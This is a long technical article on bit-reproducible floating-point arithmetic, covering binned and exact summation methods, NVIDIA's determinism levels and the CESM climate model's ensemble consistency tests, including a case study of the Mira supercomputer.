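The method uses rounding to cut off a slice. On the three-digit machine, neighbouring numbers between 10,000 and 100,000 are 100 apart. If the machine adds 1,230 to 50,000, the exact sum, 51,230, rounds to 51,200. Subtracting 50,000 leaves 1,200, which is the slice for the hundreds bin, and subtracting 1,200 from 1,230 leaves 30 for the units. Ordinary processors can do this very fast because it takes only a few additions and subtractions.

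Ties, however, would make the result depend on order again. IEEE 754 normally rounds a tie to the neighbour whose last digit is even, so 50,000 + 150 gives 50,200, but 50,100 + 150 also gives 50,200. This adds 200 in one case and 100 in the other, depending on what was already in the bin. Ahrens and colleagues prevent ties by setting the last binary digit of the number to 1 before they add it. This is like replacing 150 with 151, which adds 200 in both cases.

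The last step of the real algorithm takes slightly more than one rounding. It adds the contents of the three bins in a fixed sequence, roughly from the largest to the smallest, and may round a few times on the way. The result is still reproducible because the bins hold the same values on every machine and the sequence never changes. If T is the exact sum of n numbers, M is the largest of them in absolute value and S is the computed result, the error is approximately bounded by

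|S − T| < n × 2⁻⁸⁰ × M + 7 × 2⁻⁵³ × |T|

The first term covers digits that fell below the lowest bin, and the second covers the final step. The bound for ordinary summation can be as large as n² × 2⁻⁵³ × M. With a million numbers, that allows an error of about one ten-thousandth of the largest number, whereas the first term of the new bound is less than 10⁻¹⁸ times that number. Most sums have far smaller errors than these worst-case bounds allow. But the ordinary sum of the sine wave had an error as large as the answer, while Demmel and colleagues got a relative error of only 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ with their reproducible method.

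A binned sum can be identical on every machine and still be wrong. Ahrens and colleagues give the example of X + X + 1 − X − X, where X is more than half the largest number the format can hold. Depending on the order, ordinary addition can return plus infinity, minus infinity, "not a number", 0 or the correct answer of 1. The binned accumulator avoids intermediate overflow and always gives the same answer, but with three bins that answer is 0, because 1 is far too small to reach the lowest bin. Users who care about such cases can keep more bins.

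Each number takes about nine floating-point operations and three operations on its bits, where ordinary summation needs one addition. The running time increases by much less. Ahrens and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Demmel and Nguyen, in which very similar algorithms took 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as conventional summation. In 2015, Demmel and colleagues reported that ReproBLAS, their library of reproducible routines, was about eight times slower on local data than routines tuned for speed, and that the gap was larger for matrix multiplication. (BLAS, the Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms, are a standard set of operations on vectors and matrices.) The two figures use different baselines, which probably explains most of the difference. The method does better when many processors share a sum, since they need to combine their results only once.

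Demmel and colleagues argued that programs often do not need a sum to be the same for every possible order. They proposed cutting the data into blocks of fixed size, adding up each block with ordinary tuned code, and using bins only to combine the block totals. This should give the same bits on any number of identical processors, but may not on different kinds of processor, because tuned code groups the numbers within a block to suit the hardware.

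### Exact sums and ExBLAS

The mathematician Ulrich Kulisch proposed the more radical solution of keeping every digit. A Kulisch accumulator is one very long fixed-point number with a place for each digit that could occur. For sums of products of 64-bit numbers, it needs 4,288 bits, of which 4,196 cover every position that a digit of a product can occupy and the rest absorb carries. This takes 67 words of memory, compared with six for the binned accumulator. The computer rounds only when it converts the finished total back to an ordinary floating-point number.

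The result is the correctly rounded sum. Like SixTrack's exponentials, it has only one permitted value, so two programmers need only agree on the numbers to add to get the same bits. A binned sum, however, also depends on the width of the bins, how many the program keeps, how it treats ties and the order of operations in the last step. Ahrens and colleagues note that other rules for ties may produce different totals, so two programs must share all these choices to get matching results.

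For a long time, most people considered the long accumulator impractical. It takes up a lot of memory, and successive numbers land in different parts of it, which prevents a processor from handling several at once. Iakymchuk and colleagues made it practical for many uses with their library, ExBLAS, which uses it only when necessary. ExBLAS first relies on TwoSum, a procedure that recovers the rounding error of an addition. On the three-digit machine, 1000 + 4 gives 1000, and TwoSum recovers the lost 4 exactly with five more additions and subtractions.

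Each thread in ExBLAS keeps a list of three to eight floating-point numbers in its fastest memory. It adds each new value to the first number, adds the error of that addition to the second, and so on down the list. It adds any error left after the last number to a long accumulator. When the thread has added all its values, it empties the list into the long accumulator, and the program combines the accumulators and rounds once.

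Exact summation takes no extra time for large sums, according to Iakymchuk and colleagues, even when the values span 90 orders of magnitude. A processor adding up a long list spends most of its time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory, so it can do the additional arithmetic while it waits. But matrix multiplication uses each number many times, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. Exact multiplication took up to 12 times as long as the team's own ordinary routine on an NVIDIA GPU, and up to 16 times as long on an AMD one. The team did not compare against NVIDIA's routine because it already used all of the chip's capacity, so the gap to the fastest available code was presumably wider. They thought a tenfold slowdown would be reasonable for such operations, but few people who pay for computing time are likely to accept that.

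A larger calculation can be made reproducible by building it from reproducible parts. In *Hierarchical Approach for Deriving a Reproducible LU factorization*, Iakymchuk, Defour and colleagues (2016) built LU factorization, a standard method for solving systems of equations, entirely from ExBLAS routines. Ordinary versions divide a column by a number α by multiplying it by 1/α, which rounds twice, so they wrote a routine that divides directly. Each step, and therefore the whole calculation, then had a unique result. But the final result is not correctly rounded, because later steps use the rounded results of earlier ones, so getting the same bits requires carrying out the same steps in the same order.

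### Whole numbers in ocean and weather models

Climate modellers already used a simpler method daily before the 2020 paper appeared. Whole-number addition involves no rounding, so Hallberg and Adcroft (2014), in *An order-invariant real-to-integer conversion sum*, convert every floating-point number into a set of 64-bit integers before adding. Their standard version uses six integers, each holding 46 bits of the number. The remaining bits leave room for adding as many as 131,071 sets before handling carries. Each processor adds its own sets, and a standard routine then combines all the processors' totals in any order.

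More than one set of integers can represent the same total, for example when a set mixes positive and negative integers. Different sets could round differently, so the program puts the final set into a standard form before converting it back to a floating-point number.

The integers work like bins that never move. They cover magnitudes from about 3 × 10⁻⁴² to 3 × 10⁴¹, a range that Hallberg and Adcroft point out includes the masses of both an electron and the sun in kilograms. Smaller values disappear, and 64-bit numbers below about 10⁻²⁶ lose some of their digits. This rarely matters to oceanographers, who know roughly how large their numbers are. Developers of a general-purpose library can't know this in advance, so bins positioned according to the largest number have an advantage there.

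Hallberg and Adcroft timed the method on an array of 64,800 numbers. It took 21 times as long as an ordinary sum with 72 processor cores, but only 3.5 times as long with 648, because communication then took up much of the time for both methods. A version with three integers took 10.5 times as long with 72 cores and 2.2 times as long with 648. Collecting all the numbers on one processor and adding them there took more than 3,000 times as long even with 72 cores. A climate model computes few global sums relative to its other work, so the extra time was almost undetectable in its total running time.

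The exact totals also helped to find mistakes. An ocean model should conserve water and salt, but rounding in the global total can hide a small leak. Hallberg and Adcroft subtracted one exact total from the next before converting back. This reduced the apparent leak in their tests by up to a factor of a thousand, to one part in 10¹⁸, without changing the simulations, so a real leak of that size would show up.

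The source code of MOM6, a widely used ocean model, cites their paper for its reproducible sums. NOAA's *mpp_efp.F90* adds the same method to the code of the main US weather forecasting model. E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model, has a similar routine. According to MOAB's *IntegerReprosum.hpp*, a C++ translation of that routine, the total is bit-identical no matter how many processors are used or how the globe is divided among them.

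A routine by Fisher (2006) at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts instead computes a very accurate sum, then rounds it to a number whose last three bits are zero to remove small differences caused by the order of summation. According to the comments in the code, this guarantees the same result in any order. In general, coarser rounding only makes disagreements rarer, because two slightly different sums can still lie on either side of a midpoint and round in opposite directions. That may be why the routine has an option to abort when a result is not reproducible.

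### NVIDIA's three levels

Version 3.1 of NVIDIA's CUDA Core Compute Libraries (CCCL) brought binned summation to NVIDIA GPUs, the most widely used hardware for AI. One of these libraries, CUB, supplies basic parallel operations. In *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* (March 2026), NVIDIA describes three levels of determinism programmers can choose from when adding up an array.

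| Level | How the GPU adds | Where results are identical |
|---|---|---|
| not_guaranteed | Groups of threads add their partial sums to a shared total as they finish | Nowhere |
| run_to_run (the default) | In a fixed tree | Repeated runs with the same settings on the same GPU |
| gpu_to_gpu | In bins, three by default | Different NVIDIA GPUs |

CUB's default level does not guarantee that two people with different GPUs will get the same sum, because CUB divides the data into tiles whose size can vary between hardware generations, according to NVIDIA's documentation. The strictest level removes this dependence, but it increases the running time by 20 to 30% for large arrays on an H200, a data-centre GPU. NVIDIA says the result also has tighter error bounds than the usual parallel method.

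The guarantee covers only NVIDIA's own GPUs. AMD, or someone writing for ordinary processors, could in principle produce the same bits, but they would have to copy NVIDIA's bins and its final step exactly. When NVIDIA announced the feature, it applied only to reductions, but the company said it planned to extend the feature to other parallel operations.

### Matrix multiplication and other gaps

Training or running a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplications, which the new levels do not cover. Each entry of the resulting matrix is a sum of products, so in principle the same methods apply. The products do not depend on order as long as the program always rounds them in the same way, and it can then add them up in bins. Ahrens and colleagues kept their accumulator small partly for this purpose, since a fast matrix routine works on many sums at once. But using nine operations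 in place of one is likely to slow the routine when the arithmetic units are already busy.

The matrix units that GPUs include for AI are a bigger obstacle. These units take two small blocks of low-precision numbers and return sums of their products. The additions happen inside the hardware, so software cannot apply binning between them or control the rounding. Two generations of GPU may therefore give different results even when they run the same software.

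Programmers can avoid the matrix units, and low precision makes exact arithmetic easier. Ahrens and colleagues point out that numbers in the 16-bit half-precision format have such a small range that ordinary 64-bit addition can sum at least 8,192 of them without rounding. Numbers in bfloat16 have a much wider range, and bins made of them would fill up after 512 additions, so Ahrens and colleagues suggest using 32-bit bins instead. Either way, the program loses the speed of the matrix units, which is the main reason for using 16-bit numbers.

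Reproducible sums also do not remove other sources of difference. Ahrens and colleagues say that they do not deal with changes of compiler or mathematical library. Some of these differences are easier to remove. LoicReynier, in *Bit-reproducibilty on GPU-accelerated Fortran*, reports sines, exponentials and similar functions that match bit for bit on Intel and ARM processors and on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, at three to four times the usual running time.

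### Accuracy or identical bits

Some numerical analysts doubt that bit-for-bit identical results are worth the trouble. Revol and Théveny advise programmers to check whether they need them or whether a guarantee of accuracy would do. They cite a talk by the computer scientist Jack Dongarra, who favoured guaranteed accuracy combined with short number formats because this saves time and energy. If an engineer designing a bridge needs four correct digits and the calculation is accurate to six, it doesn't matter whether two computers agree on the sixteenth.

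Disagreement between machines can even be useful, because a result that changes a lot with the order of addition is probably unreliable. A programmer who forces all machines to agree will not get this warning. Revol and Théveny also quote a concern from a study of climate models that rounding might push a simulation from one stable climate into another. They argue that such modellers need to know which climate the system ends up in more than they need matching digits.

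Interval arithmetic is one way to guarantee accuracy. The program computes a lower and an upper limit for each quantity, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up, so the exact answer must lie between them. On the three-digit machine, adding 1000 and 4 gives the interval from 1000 to 1010, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 to 1020. Adding the 4s first gives 1000 to 1010. The two orders give different intervals, but both contain the exact sum, 1008. If two machines returned intervals that did not overlap, at least one would have made a mistake.

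This is an attractive way to compare results from different hardware, but it has practical problems. Revol and Théveny warn that compilers and libraries often ignore the instruction to round up or down, which can make the interval's limits wrong. On some processors, switching between rounding up and rounding down makes a calculation 10 to 100 times slower. Intervals also tend to grow, and a very wide interval is of little use for comparing results.

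The main reason to want bit-identical results is debugging. If a program fails once in a hundred runs and nobody can reproduce the failure, the cause is very hard to find. Revol and Théveny point out that without bit-identical results, it is also impossible to test a program against a trusted version, because a mismatch may be only rounding. Physicists may need to rerun a simulation to study a rare event closely. Some parallel programs compute the same quantity on several processors and assume that the results are equal. If they differ, the processors may take different branches and wait for each other forever.

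Ahrens and colleagues add contracts to the list. Several parties may have to agree on the result of a simulation, such as one that tests whether a proposed building would survive an earthquake. A guarantee of accuracy may be enough if everyone is honest and the result is far from the legal limit. It is less useful to an auditor who suspects a secret change to the program, because the effect of a small enough change will stay within the guaranteed error bounds.

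The designers of the Java programming language faced the same choice in the 1990s. They originally wanted every program to give the same results on every machine, so they prohibited fused multiply-adds, longer number formats and any reordering of operations. William Kahan, the main architect of IEEE 754, attacked these rules in 1998, mainly because Java did not properly handle exceptions such as overflow and banned longer formats that would have made results more accurate. Proposals for looser rules followed, and programmers who wanted the original rules could ask for them with a keyword.

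Binned summation weakens this objection because it gives both identical bits and better accuracy. It still slows programs down, by an amount that depends on the operation. Hallberg and Adcroft's sums add almost nothing to the running time of a climate model, and a 20 to 30% slowdown on a GPU is modest for a step that usually takes up a small part of a program. Dongarra's argument is still strong for matrix multiplication, where slowdowns of ten times or more would apply to most of the work.

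## Statistical agreement instead of identical bits: the CESM ensemble test

Correct rounding and order-independent sums let different machines return the same bits. The developers of the Community Earth System Model (CESM), most of them at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), instead let the bits differ and test whether the difference matters. CESM simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land, ice and rivers, and in 2015 it had about 1.5 million lines of code. Repeating a run gives identical results if the model version, machine and number of processors stay the same. Otherwise the last digits differ, and these small differences grow because the model is chaotic.

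### Earlier checks

*A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) describes how CESM's developers used to check a port of the model to a new machine. They ran it there, usually for 400 simulated years, and compared the output with the same simulation from a trusted machine. A senior climate scientist then decided whether to approve the results. This took a lot of computing time and relied on personal judgement, since nobody had defined how large a difference counts as a change of climate. It also discouraged programmers from making the model faster, because any change that altered the last digits of the output had to go through the same check.

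In 1997 Rosinski and Williamson proposed a check that needed less computing, later called PerGro, for perturbation growth. They ran the model twice on a trusted machine, with a tiny difference in starting temperatures, and measured how fast the two runs drifted apart over several days. A port also introduces tiny differences, so if nothing else has changed, its results should drift away from the trusted ones no faster than those two runs drifted apart.

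PerGro stopped working with version 5 of CESM's atmosphere model, CAM. A climate model cannot simulate individual clouds, so it estimates their effects with simplified formulas called parameterizations. CAM5's parameterizations are ill-conditioned, meaning a tiny change in input can produce a large change in output. Differences the size of a rounding error grew past PerGro's tolerances within the first few time steps, so even a correct port would have failed.

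### How the 2015 test works

Baker and colleagues wanted a test that needed neither centuries of simulation nor an expert. They used an ensemble of accepted runs to measure internal variability, the spread that comes from chaos alone. A new configuration fails if its results lie outside that spread too often.

The ensemble consisted of 151 one-year simulations run on Yellowstone, an NCAR supercomputer, using an Intel compiler. The runs differed only in random changes of order 10⁻¹⁴ to the atmosphere's starting temperatures. Within simulated hours, these changes grow as large as the errors in a weather forecast's starting data. A year is too short to establish a climate but long enough to show how far the runs spread. Only the atmosphere and land were simulated, while ocean and sea ice conditions came from data. Each run took a couple of hours on fewer than a thousand processor cores, and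 all 151 could run at the same time.

CAM writes out 134 variables by default. Baker and colleagues excluded 14 that were redundant or did not vary, and averaged each of the remaining 120 over the whole year and globe. This reduced a simulation with nearly 1.5 million grid points to 120 numbers.

These numbers have very different units and sizes, so the test standardises them:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the global mean of a variable in one run, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that variable across the ensemble. If z is 2, the run lies two standard deviations above the ensemble's mean.

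Many of the variables rise and fall together (52 of the 120 were highly correlated), so one harmless fluctuation could push dozens of them outside their usual range at once. This makes it hard to choose how many out-of-range variables should count as a failure. Baker and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, which replaces the variables with weighted sums of them, called principal components. These components are uncorrelated across the ensemble. The first is the weighted sum that varies most from run to run, and each later one varies as much as possible while remaining uncorrelated with those before it. The first accounted for about 21% of the total variance and the second for about 17%.

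Principal components can also reveal an unusual combination of ordinary values. *The ensemble consistency test* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of heavy rain with no clouds. Suppose rainfall and cloud cover have a correlation of 0.9 across the ensemble, and a new run has rainfall 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and cloud cover 1.5 below. Neither value is unusual on its own, but the difference between the two normally varies little, and in this run it is 6.7 standard deviations from its mean.

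The test uses the first 50 components because a programming error may show up in a minor one. Analysts often keep only the few that account for most of the variance.

To check a new configuration, a user runs three one-year simulations with it, each with a different tiny change to the starting temperatures. The program standardises the results with the ensemble's means and standard deviations, then computes the 50 components with the ensemble's weights. A component fails in a run if its value lies more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's mean for that component. The configuration fails the test if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

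Creating the ensemble takes most of the work. CESM's software engineers do this when they release a version meant to change the simulated climate. They store the means, standard deviations and weights in a small file distributed with the model, so users need to simulate only three years themselves.

### The false positive rate

If the components follow a normal distribution, each component of a harmless run has probability r = 0.0455 of falling more than two standard deviations from the mean. With 50 components, about 90% of harmless runs would have at least one outside that range, so the test requires repeated failures.

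The probability that a component fails in at least two of three harmless runs is

p = 3r²(1 − r) + r³ ≈ 0.0060

If the components are independent, the number that fail in this way follows a binomial distribution. The chance that none of the 50 fails is 73.9%, that exactly one fails is 22.4%, and that exactly two fail is 3.3%. That leaves about 0.35% for three or more, which is the false positive rate. *Contained Chaos* (Hammerling, Baker and colleagues, 2023) gives the same result, 0.3466%.

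Baker and colleagues report a rate of 0.5%, which they found by trying various settings in simulations. The gap probably comes from the limited number of runs in the ensemble. Price-Broncucia and colleagues explain that a small ensemble makes the largest components look more variable than they are and the smallest ones less variable. The accepted range is then too narrow for the small components, so harmless runs fail too often, and too wide for the large ones, so the test can miss real changes. These errors do not cancel, and a larger ensemble reduces both.

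Either rate is low enough for practical use, but both apply only to new runs of the configuration that produced the ensemble. A harmless change of compiler may shift the results slightly, and the calculation does not cover how often such a change will fail the test.

### Controlled trials

Baker and colleagues therefore tried changes whose outcome they thought they knew. They expected five to be harmless: switching off compiler optimisation, using a newer Intel compiler, running without threads, and using compilers from two other suppliers, PGI and GNU. All five passed. The GNU runs had two failing components, one fewer than it takes to fail the test, and the others had one or none.

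Climate scientists also suggested eleven changes to the model's parameters that they expected to affect the climate. The new values were plausible, since other configurations of CAM use them. Ten of the eleven changes failed the test. Reducing a factor for dust emissions from 0.55 to 0.45 made nine of the 50 components fail. The other nine failing changes, which affected clouds, rain, airborne particles and the motion of the air, each made between 24 and 45 components fail.

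The eleventh change, called NU, passed with only one failing component. It reduced the strength of horizontal diffusion by a tenth. Horizontal diffusion smooths out sharp differences between neighbouring grid points, and weakening it mainly affects small-scale features and extremes such as very heavy rain. The test uses only averages over a whole year and the whole globe, which this change hardly affects.

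These results show that the test can separate rounding differences from substantial changes to the physics. They say less about its statistical power for small changes, because the team tried only one size of change for each parameter and ran each test once. (Developers of another climate model, E3SM, later measured the power of a comparable test.)

The test has also found unintentional errors. CESM's developers replaced the sea ice model with a new version that was not supposed to change the simulated climate. Under each of three compilers, at most one principal component failed with the old version, but 19 or 20 failed with the new one. The developers then found several errors and some parameters that needed adjusting. Separate tests of the sea ice model had missed the errors because they appeared only when the ice cover came from data.

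In another case, an aggressive optimisation setting passed with two versions of the Intel compiler but failed on 38 components with a third. Baker and colleagues suspected a fault in that version. Finding it in such a large program would have taken a long time, so they decided it was more productive to avoid that compiler.

Of nine other supercomputers and clusters that CESM supported, three failed the test, with four or five failing components each. Baker and colleagues admit that results this close to the threshold are hard to distinguish from natural variability.

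### Nine time steps instead of a year

*Nine time steps* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2018) shortened the runs from a year to four and a half hours of simulated time. The new test compares results with the spread of an ensemble at the same time step. If small differences grow quickly, the ensemble spreads just as quickly, so the accepted range already allows for that growth. Many modellers had thought such short runs would not work, because the rapid growth of small differences in CAM5 had already made PerGro useless, but PerGro compared results with the expected growth of rounding errors instead of an ensemble's spread.

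The runs have to be long enough for a tiny change in temperature to affect the other variables, but short enough that chaos does not hide a mistake. Milroy and colleagues ran the model with and without such a change and counted how many digits of each global mean still agreed. By the tenth step, nearly all the variables agreed to only a few digits. The researchers chose the ninth step because the model calculates some variables only at certain steps, and the ninth was the last such step in their comparison. Nine variables had not yet begun to vary, so they used the other 108.

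To choose the size of the ensemble, they made 801 runs that differed only in their starting temperatures. They repeatedly drew some of these at random as the ensemble and tested other runs against it. Since the temperature differences were harmless, every failure was a false positive. The smallest ensemble that kept the typical false-positive rate below 0.5%, with little variation between draws, had 350 runs. A nine-step run takes about a seventieth as much computation as a one-year run.

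Because each run took little computing time, Milroy and colleagues could also measure how often a change fails the test. For each change, they made 30 runs and tested all 4,060 possible groups of three. These groups overlap, so they provide less evidence than 4,060 separate tests would, but far more than a single test.

The short and long tests usually agreed. The ten parameter changes that had failed in 2015 now failed in every group. Runs with other compilers failed in at most 0.1% of groups, and five small code edits failed in at most 0.7%. One of these edits, which calculated the saturation pressure of water vapour in 32-bit instead of 64-bit arithmetic, never failed.

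The test also covers the land model, which exchanges data with the atmosphere every 30 simulated minutes. Runs that lowered the land model's carbon dioxide concentration from 367 to 280 parts per million, roughly the pre-industrial level, failed every time. Runs that switched off heating and air conditioning in cities almost always passed, even though this is also a real change to the model. The team had expected this, because cities cover less than 1% of the land.

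Milroy and colleagues also looked for changes that gave different results on the two tests. For the one-year test, they used a newer ensemble of 300 runs from three compilers.

| Change | Failures in the one-year test | Failures in the nine-step test |
|---|---|---|
| Different random number generator in the radiation code | 4.7% | 99.4% |
| Different time-stepping method for the motion of the air | 2.5% | 100% |
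| Different frequency for calculating how the air carries substances | 1.8% | 100% |
| No reflection of sunlight north of 57°N (CPL_BUG) | 41.6% | 0.1% |
| Soil drainage coefficient 10,000 times as large | 30.7% | 0.1% |
| Horizontal diffusion reduced by a tenth (NU) | 33.0% | 100% |
| No reflection of sunlight from bare glacier ice | 12.8% | 96.3% |

The changes in the top three rows affect the weather over a few hours but should not affect the climate. For example, a different random number generator changes the pattern of the simulated clouds at first, but the effect disappears in the yearly averages. Modellers would want to accept such changes, so the nine-step test is too strict for these cases.

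CPL_BUG sets the albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, to zero across the far north. The runs start on 1 January, when the region is almost dark, so there is hardly any sunlight to absorb in the first few hours. The one-year test can detect the effect because it includes the summer, when the sun shines there almost constantly, but it still missed the bug in 58% of cases. A developer who ran both tests once would more likely than not have accepted the faulty model. A second set of short runs starting in July would presumably have caught the bug.

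The change to soil drainage passed the nine-step test because its effects begin deep underground and take months to reach the atmosphere. Milroy and colleagues designed both this change and CPL_BUG to escape that test. They had consulted climate scientists and software engineers and tried many other changes, but none of the suggested changes passed the nine-step test and failed the long one. This is some reassurance that the nine-step test catches honest mistakes, but the two examples show that someone who knows the starting date and length of the runs can design a serious change that will pass.

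The nine-step test detected NU every time, because it uses values from a single moment rather than annual averages, which can hide small-scale effects. The one-year test detected it in a third of cases, so NU's pass in 2015 may have been partly luck. The result for glacier ice surprised the team, because the change affected only 0.36% of grid cells. They traced it to four variables for sunlight under clear skies, which normally vary so little between runs that a tiny shift stands out. Over a year, feedbacks in the atmosphere spread the effect and blurred the difference.

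Milroy and colleagues recommend starting with the nine-step test and accepting a configuration that passes. If the configuration fails, the user should run the one-year test, and a second failure confirms the problem. If it passes the one-year test, the change may be harmless, as with the random number generator, or it may need more than a year to show its full effect, as with NU. The tests cannot distinguish these cases, so the user has to know what the change does.

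### Which runs belong in the ensemble

The result also depends on which runs the developers accept as the standard of comparison. For a machine close to the threshold, the choice of compiler for those runs can decide whether it passes. The original ensemble came from one compiler on one machine and varied only the starting temperatures. Baker and colleagues built three more ensembles of 151 runs, using the GNU compiler, the PGI compiler, and the Intel compiler without optimisation. They then took eight sets of new runs from each of two machines that had narrowly failed, and compared them with all four ensembles. The number of failing components depended on the ensemble, and each ensemble gave a mixture of passes and failures.

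*Towards characterizing the variability of statistically consistent Community Earth System Model simulations* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2016) studied this problem and recommended an ensemble of 300 or 453 one-year runs, split equally among the Intel, GNU and PGI compilers. It found that such an ensemble classified new runs more accurately. If each compiler shifts the results slightly, an ensemble from one compiler makes the accepted range too narrow for the others, while a mixed ensemble includes these shifts. The nine-step test seems to have less need for a mixed ensemble, since runs from all three compilers passed it even though its ensemble varied only the starting temperatures.

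Including a compiler in the ensemble means accepting its results as correct. If that compiler has a fault, the ensemble will include its effects, and other runs with the same fault will be more likely to pass. A wider accepted range also makes unrelated mistakes of a similar size easier to miss.

The test cannot detect a badly chosen ensemble. Price-Broncucia and colleagues point out that it can show that two configurations differ but not which of them is correct, and that a new configuration that fails might even be closer to the real physics. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they can never be certain their ensemble is right. Their confidence in it comes partly from the experience of CESM's scientists. The new method therefore still relies on expert judgement, but for choosing the ensemble rather than for assessing each port, and developers choose an ensemble much less often.

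### A separate test for the ocean

Global averages are less useful for the ocean. Currents can vary a lot between runs near the equator and hardly at all in other regions, so a global average can hide an error in a region with little variation. CESM's ocean model, POP, also has only five main variables: temperature, salinity, sea surface height and the two horizontal components of the current. Its developers used to check a port by simulating five days and comparing only the sea surface height with a standard result.

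Baker, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating statistical consistency in the ocean model component*, compare the results at every grid point instead. Their ensemble has 40 one-year runs with tiny differences in the starting ocean temperatures. For each of five variables, they record the ensemble's mean and standard deviation at each point for the twelfth month. The test needs only one new run, which passes if, for every variable, at least 90% of points lie within three standard deviations of the ensemble's mean.

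Changing the number of processor cores had almost no effect, with at most 1.2% of temperature points lying outside the range. Doubling a coefficient for vertical mixing gave a borderline result, while multiplying it by five or ten caused a clear failure. The test could also assess the model's solver, which repeats a calculation until the remaining error falls below a set limit. Relaxing that limit from the usual 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹⁰ gave a borderline result. An earlier method, which compared average differences between runs, had given little sign of this.

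Most changes of compiler and machine passed easily, with about 99% of points in range. One version of the PGI compiler failed, with less than 9% of points in range for the currents and less than 1% for the other three variables. The team did not find the cause, but a later version of the compiler passed, so the earlier one may have had a fault that was since corrected. If the team had used that version to build an ensemble, its results would have become part of the standard.

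The 90% rule leaves plenty of room for harmless differences, because about 99.7% of values in a normal distribution lie within three standard deviations of the mean. But the test counts only how many points are out of range, not how far outside they are, so an error confined to less than a tenth of the points would pass however large it was. The test also leaves out enclosed seas such as the Mediterranean, where the model adjusts the salinity artificially.

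Baker and colleagues drive the ocean model with a repeating year of average weather so that chaos in the atmosphere doesn't dominate the results. They say that with a simulated atmosphere, natural events such as El Niño would make correct runs fail the test.

### HECT: training a classifier to find the difference

Dalmasso, Vincent and colleagues (2020), in *HECT*, criticise the atmosphere tests for discarding too much information. By their count, a nine-step run produces about 1.7 billion numbers, which the test reduces to 50. They argue that this lowers the test's statistical power and that the method has no theoretical guarantees about how often it errs.

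They propose training a classifier, such as a neural network, to distinguish accepted runs from new ones. For each run Xᵢ, the classifier estimates the probability r(Xᵢ) that it is a new run. If the two kinds of run are indistinguishable, the best estimate is the same for all of them, namely the share of new runs in the data, π. With N runs in total, the test measures how far the estimates depart from this:

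T = (1/N) × Σ (r(Xᵢ) − π)²

A large T means the classifier found a difference. To set a threshold for T, the user calculates it for many sets of accepted runs and sees how much it varies when nothing has changed. The classifier could work with maps or sequences of time steps instead of global averages, and could show where and when the runs differ.

Dalmasso and colleagues described only planned experiments, so they did not show that HECT performs better. It may be hard to train a flexible classifier with 350 accepted runs and three new ones, and they suggest starting from networks already trained on other data. Two points also weaken the case for using more information. The one-year test missed NU because of averaging, but the nine-step test detected it every time with the same 50 components. Price-Broncucia and colleagues also say that, for the atmosphere, it seems very difficult to find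 a realistic change that does not affect the global averages. The binomial calculation now supplies part of the missing theory by giving a false positive rate under idealised assumptions, but there is no similar formula for power, which depends on the kind of change.

### How CESM uses the tests now

The tests have been part of CESM's code since 2016, and by 2025 developers had retuned the short test for a much larger model. Price-Broncucia and colleagues found that the number of usable atmosphere variables had grown from 108 to 275, and describing 95% of the variance now took 130 components. With that many components, the old limit of two standard deviations would give a theoretical false positive rate of about 4.4%. They widened the limit to 2.24, which lowers the theoretical rate to 0.2% and leaves a margin for imperfect estimates. They also shortened the runs to seven time steps and enlarged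 the ensemble to 1,800 runs. The measured rate was then about 0.5% on a two-degree grid and 0.6% on a one-degree grid.

They also developed a general procedure for applying the method to other models and tried it on MPAS-A, another atmosphere model. For MPAS-A, the test needed 12 time steps, 26 components and 200 runs. Harmless changes failed the test in less than 0.5% of cases. The test generally detected parameter changes above a threshold that ranged from 1% to 10%, depending on the parameter.

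The developers could not use the test to compare 64-bit and 32-bit versions of the model. The test creates independent runs by changing the starting temperatures slightly, but in 32-bit arithmetic a change that small disappears in rounding, so all the runs would be identical. The developers expected a full switch to 32-bit arithmetic to fail, but how to test such a switch remains an open question.

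In *Ensemble Consistency Tests for ESM Development*, Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2024) say that CESM's developers use the tests to check ports and code optimisations, including work on GPUs. They add that the nine-step test is the default, and that developers use the one-year test only after an unexpected failure. ESMCI's *CESM-ECT (CESM Ensemble Consistency Test)*, part of the documentation for CESM's supporting software, lists these two atmosphere tests and the ocean test, and mentions a web server for the atmosphere tests.

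Users no longer need to be climate experts to run a test, but finding out why it failed may take a great deal of expertise. The result shows which components were out of range, but each component mixes all the variables, so the result does little to locate the fault in the model's more than two million lines of code. Hammerling and colleagues call finding the cause a much harder problem that is still open. They recall one port to a new supercomputer whose failure occupied more than ten people for several months.

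## One supercomputer that disagreed: CESM on Mira

Mira, an IBM supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, failed CESM's consistency test twice, for unrelated reasons. One failure came from a programming mistake that did no harm on other machines. The other came from fused multiply-add (FMA) instructions, which Mira carried out correctly under the rules of floating-point arithmetic.

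### A mistake that only one machine revealed

Baker and colleagues tried an early version of their test, which compared standardised averages and did not yet use principal components, on a pre-release version of CESM 1.2. Mira failed decisively, while all the other supported machines passed. After a long investigation of Mira's output, the developers found that the atmosphere model's energy balance was wrong. They traced this to an error in the stochastic cloud generator, which uses random numbers to represent clouds too small for the model's grid.

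The error appeared only on big-endian machines, and Mira was the only one CESM supported. A big-endian machine stores a number with its most significant byte first, while a little-endian machine, such as an ordinary PC, puts that byte last. The four-byte whole number 1 is therefore stored as 0, 0, 0, 1 on Mira and 1, 0, 0, 0 on a PC. This normally makes no difference, because each machine reads bytes in the same order as it writes them. But if a program stores the number and then reads only the first byte, it gets 0 on Mira and 1 on a PC. *Keeping Science on Keel When Software Moves* (Ahn, Baker and colleagues, 2021) describes the error as a bug in a random number generator. Such generators often work on individual bits and bytes, so they are a likely place for this kind of mistake.

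Most of the machines produced correct results, and Mira's hardware was fine. The mistake was in the source code they all shared. If the developers had trusted the majority and dropped Mira from their list, the mistake would have stayed in the program until somebody ran it on another big-endian machine.

By contrast, the sea ice upgrade from version 4 to version 5 of the Community Ice Code (CICE) failed the test on every supported machine, including Yellowstone, which had produced the reference runs. No single machine or compiler could explain that, so the new code was the most likely cause.

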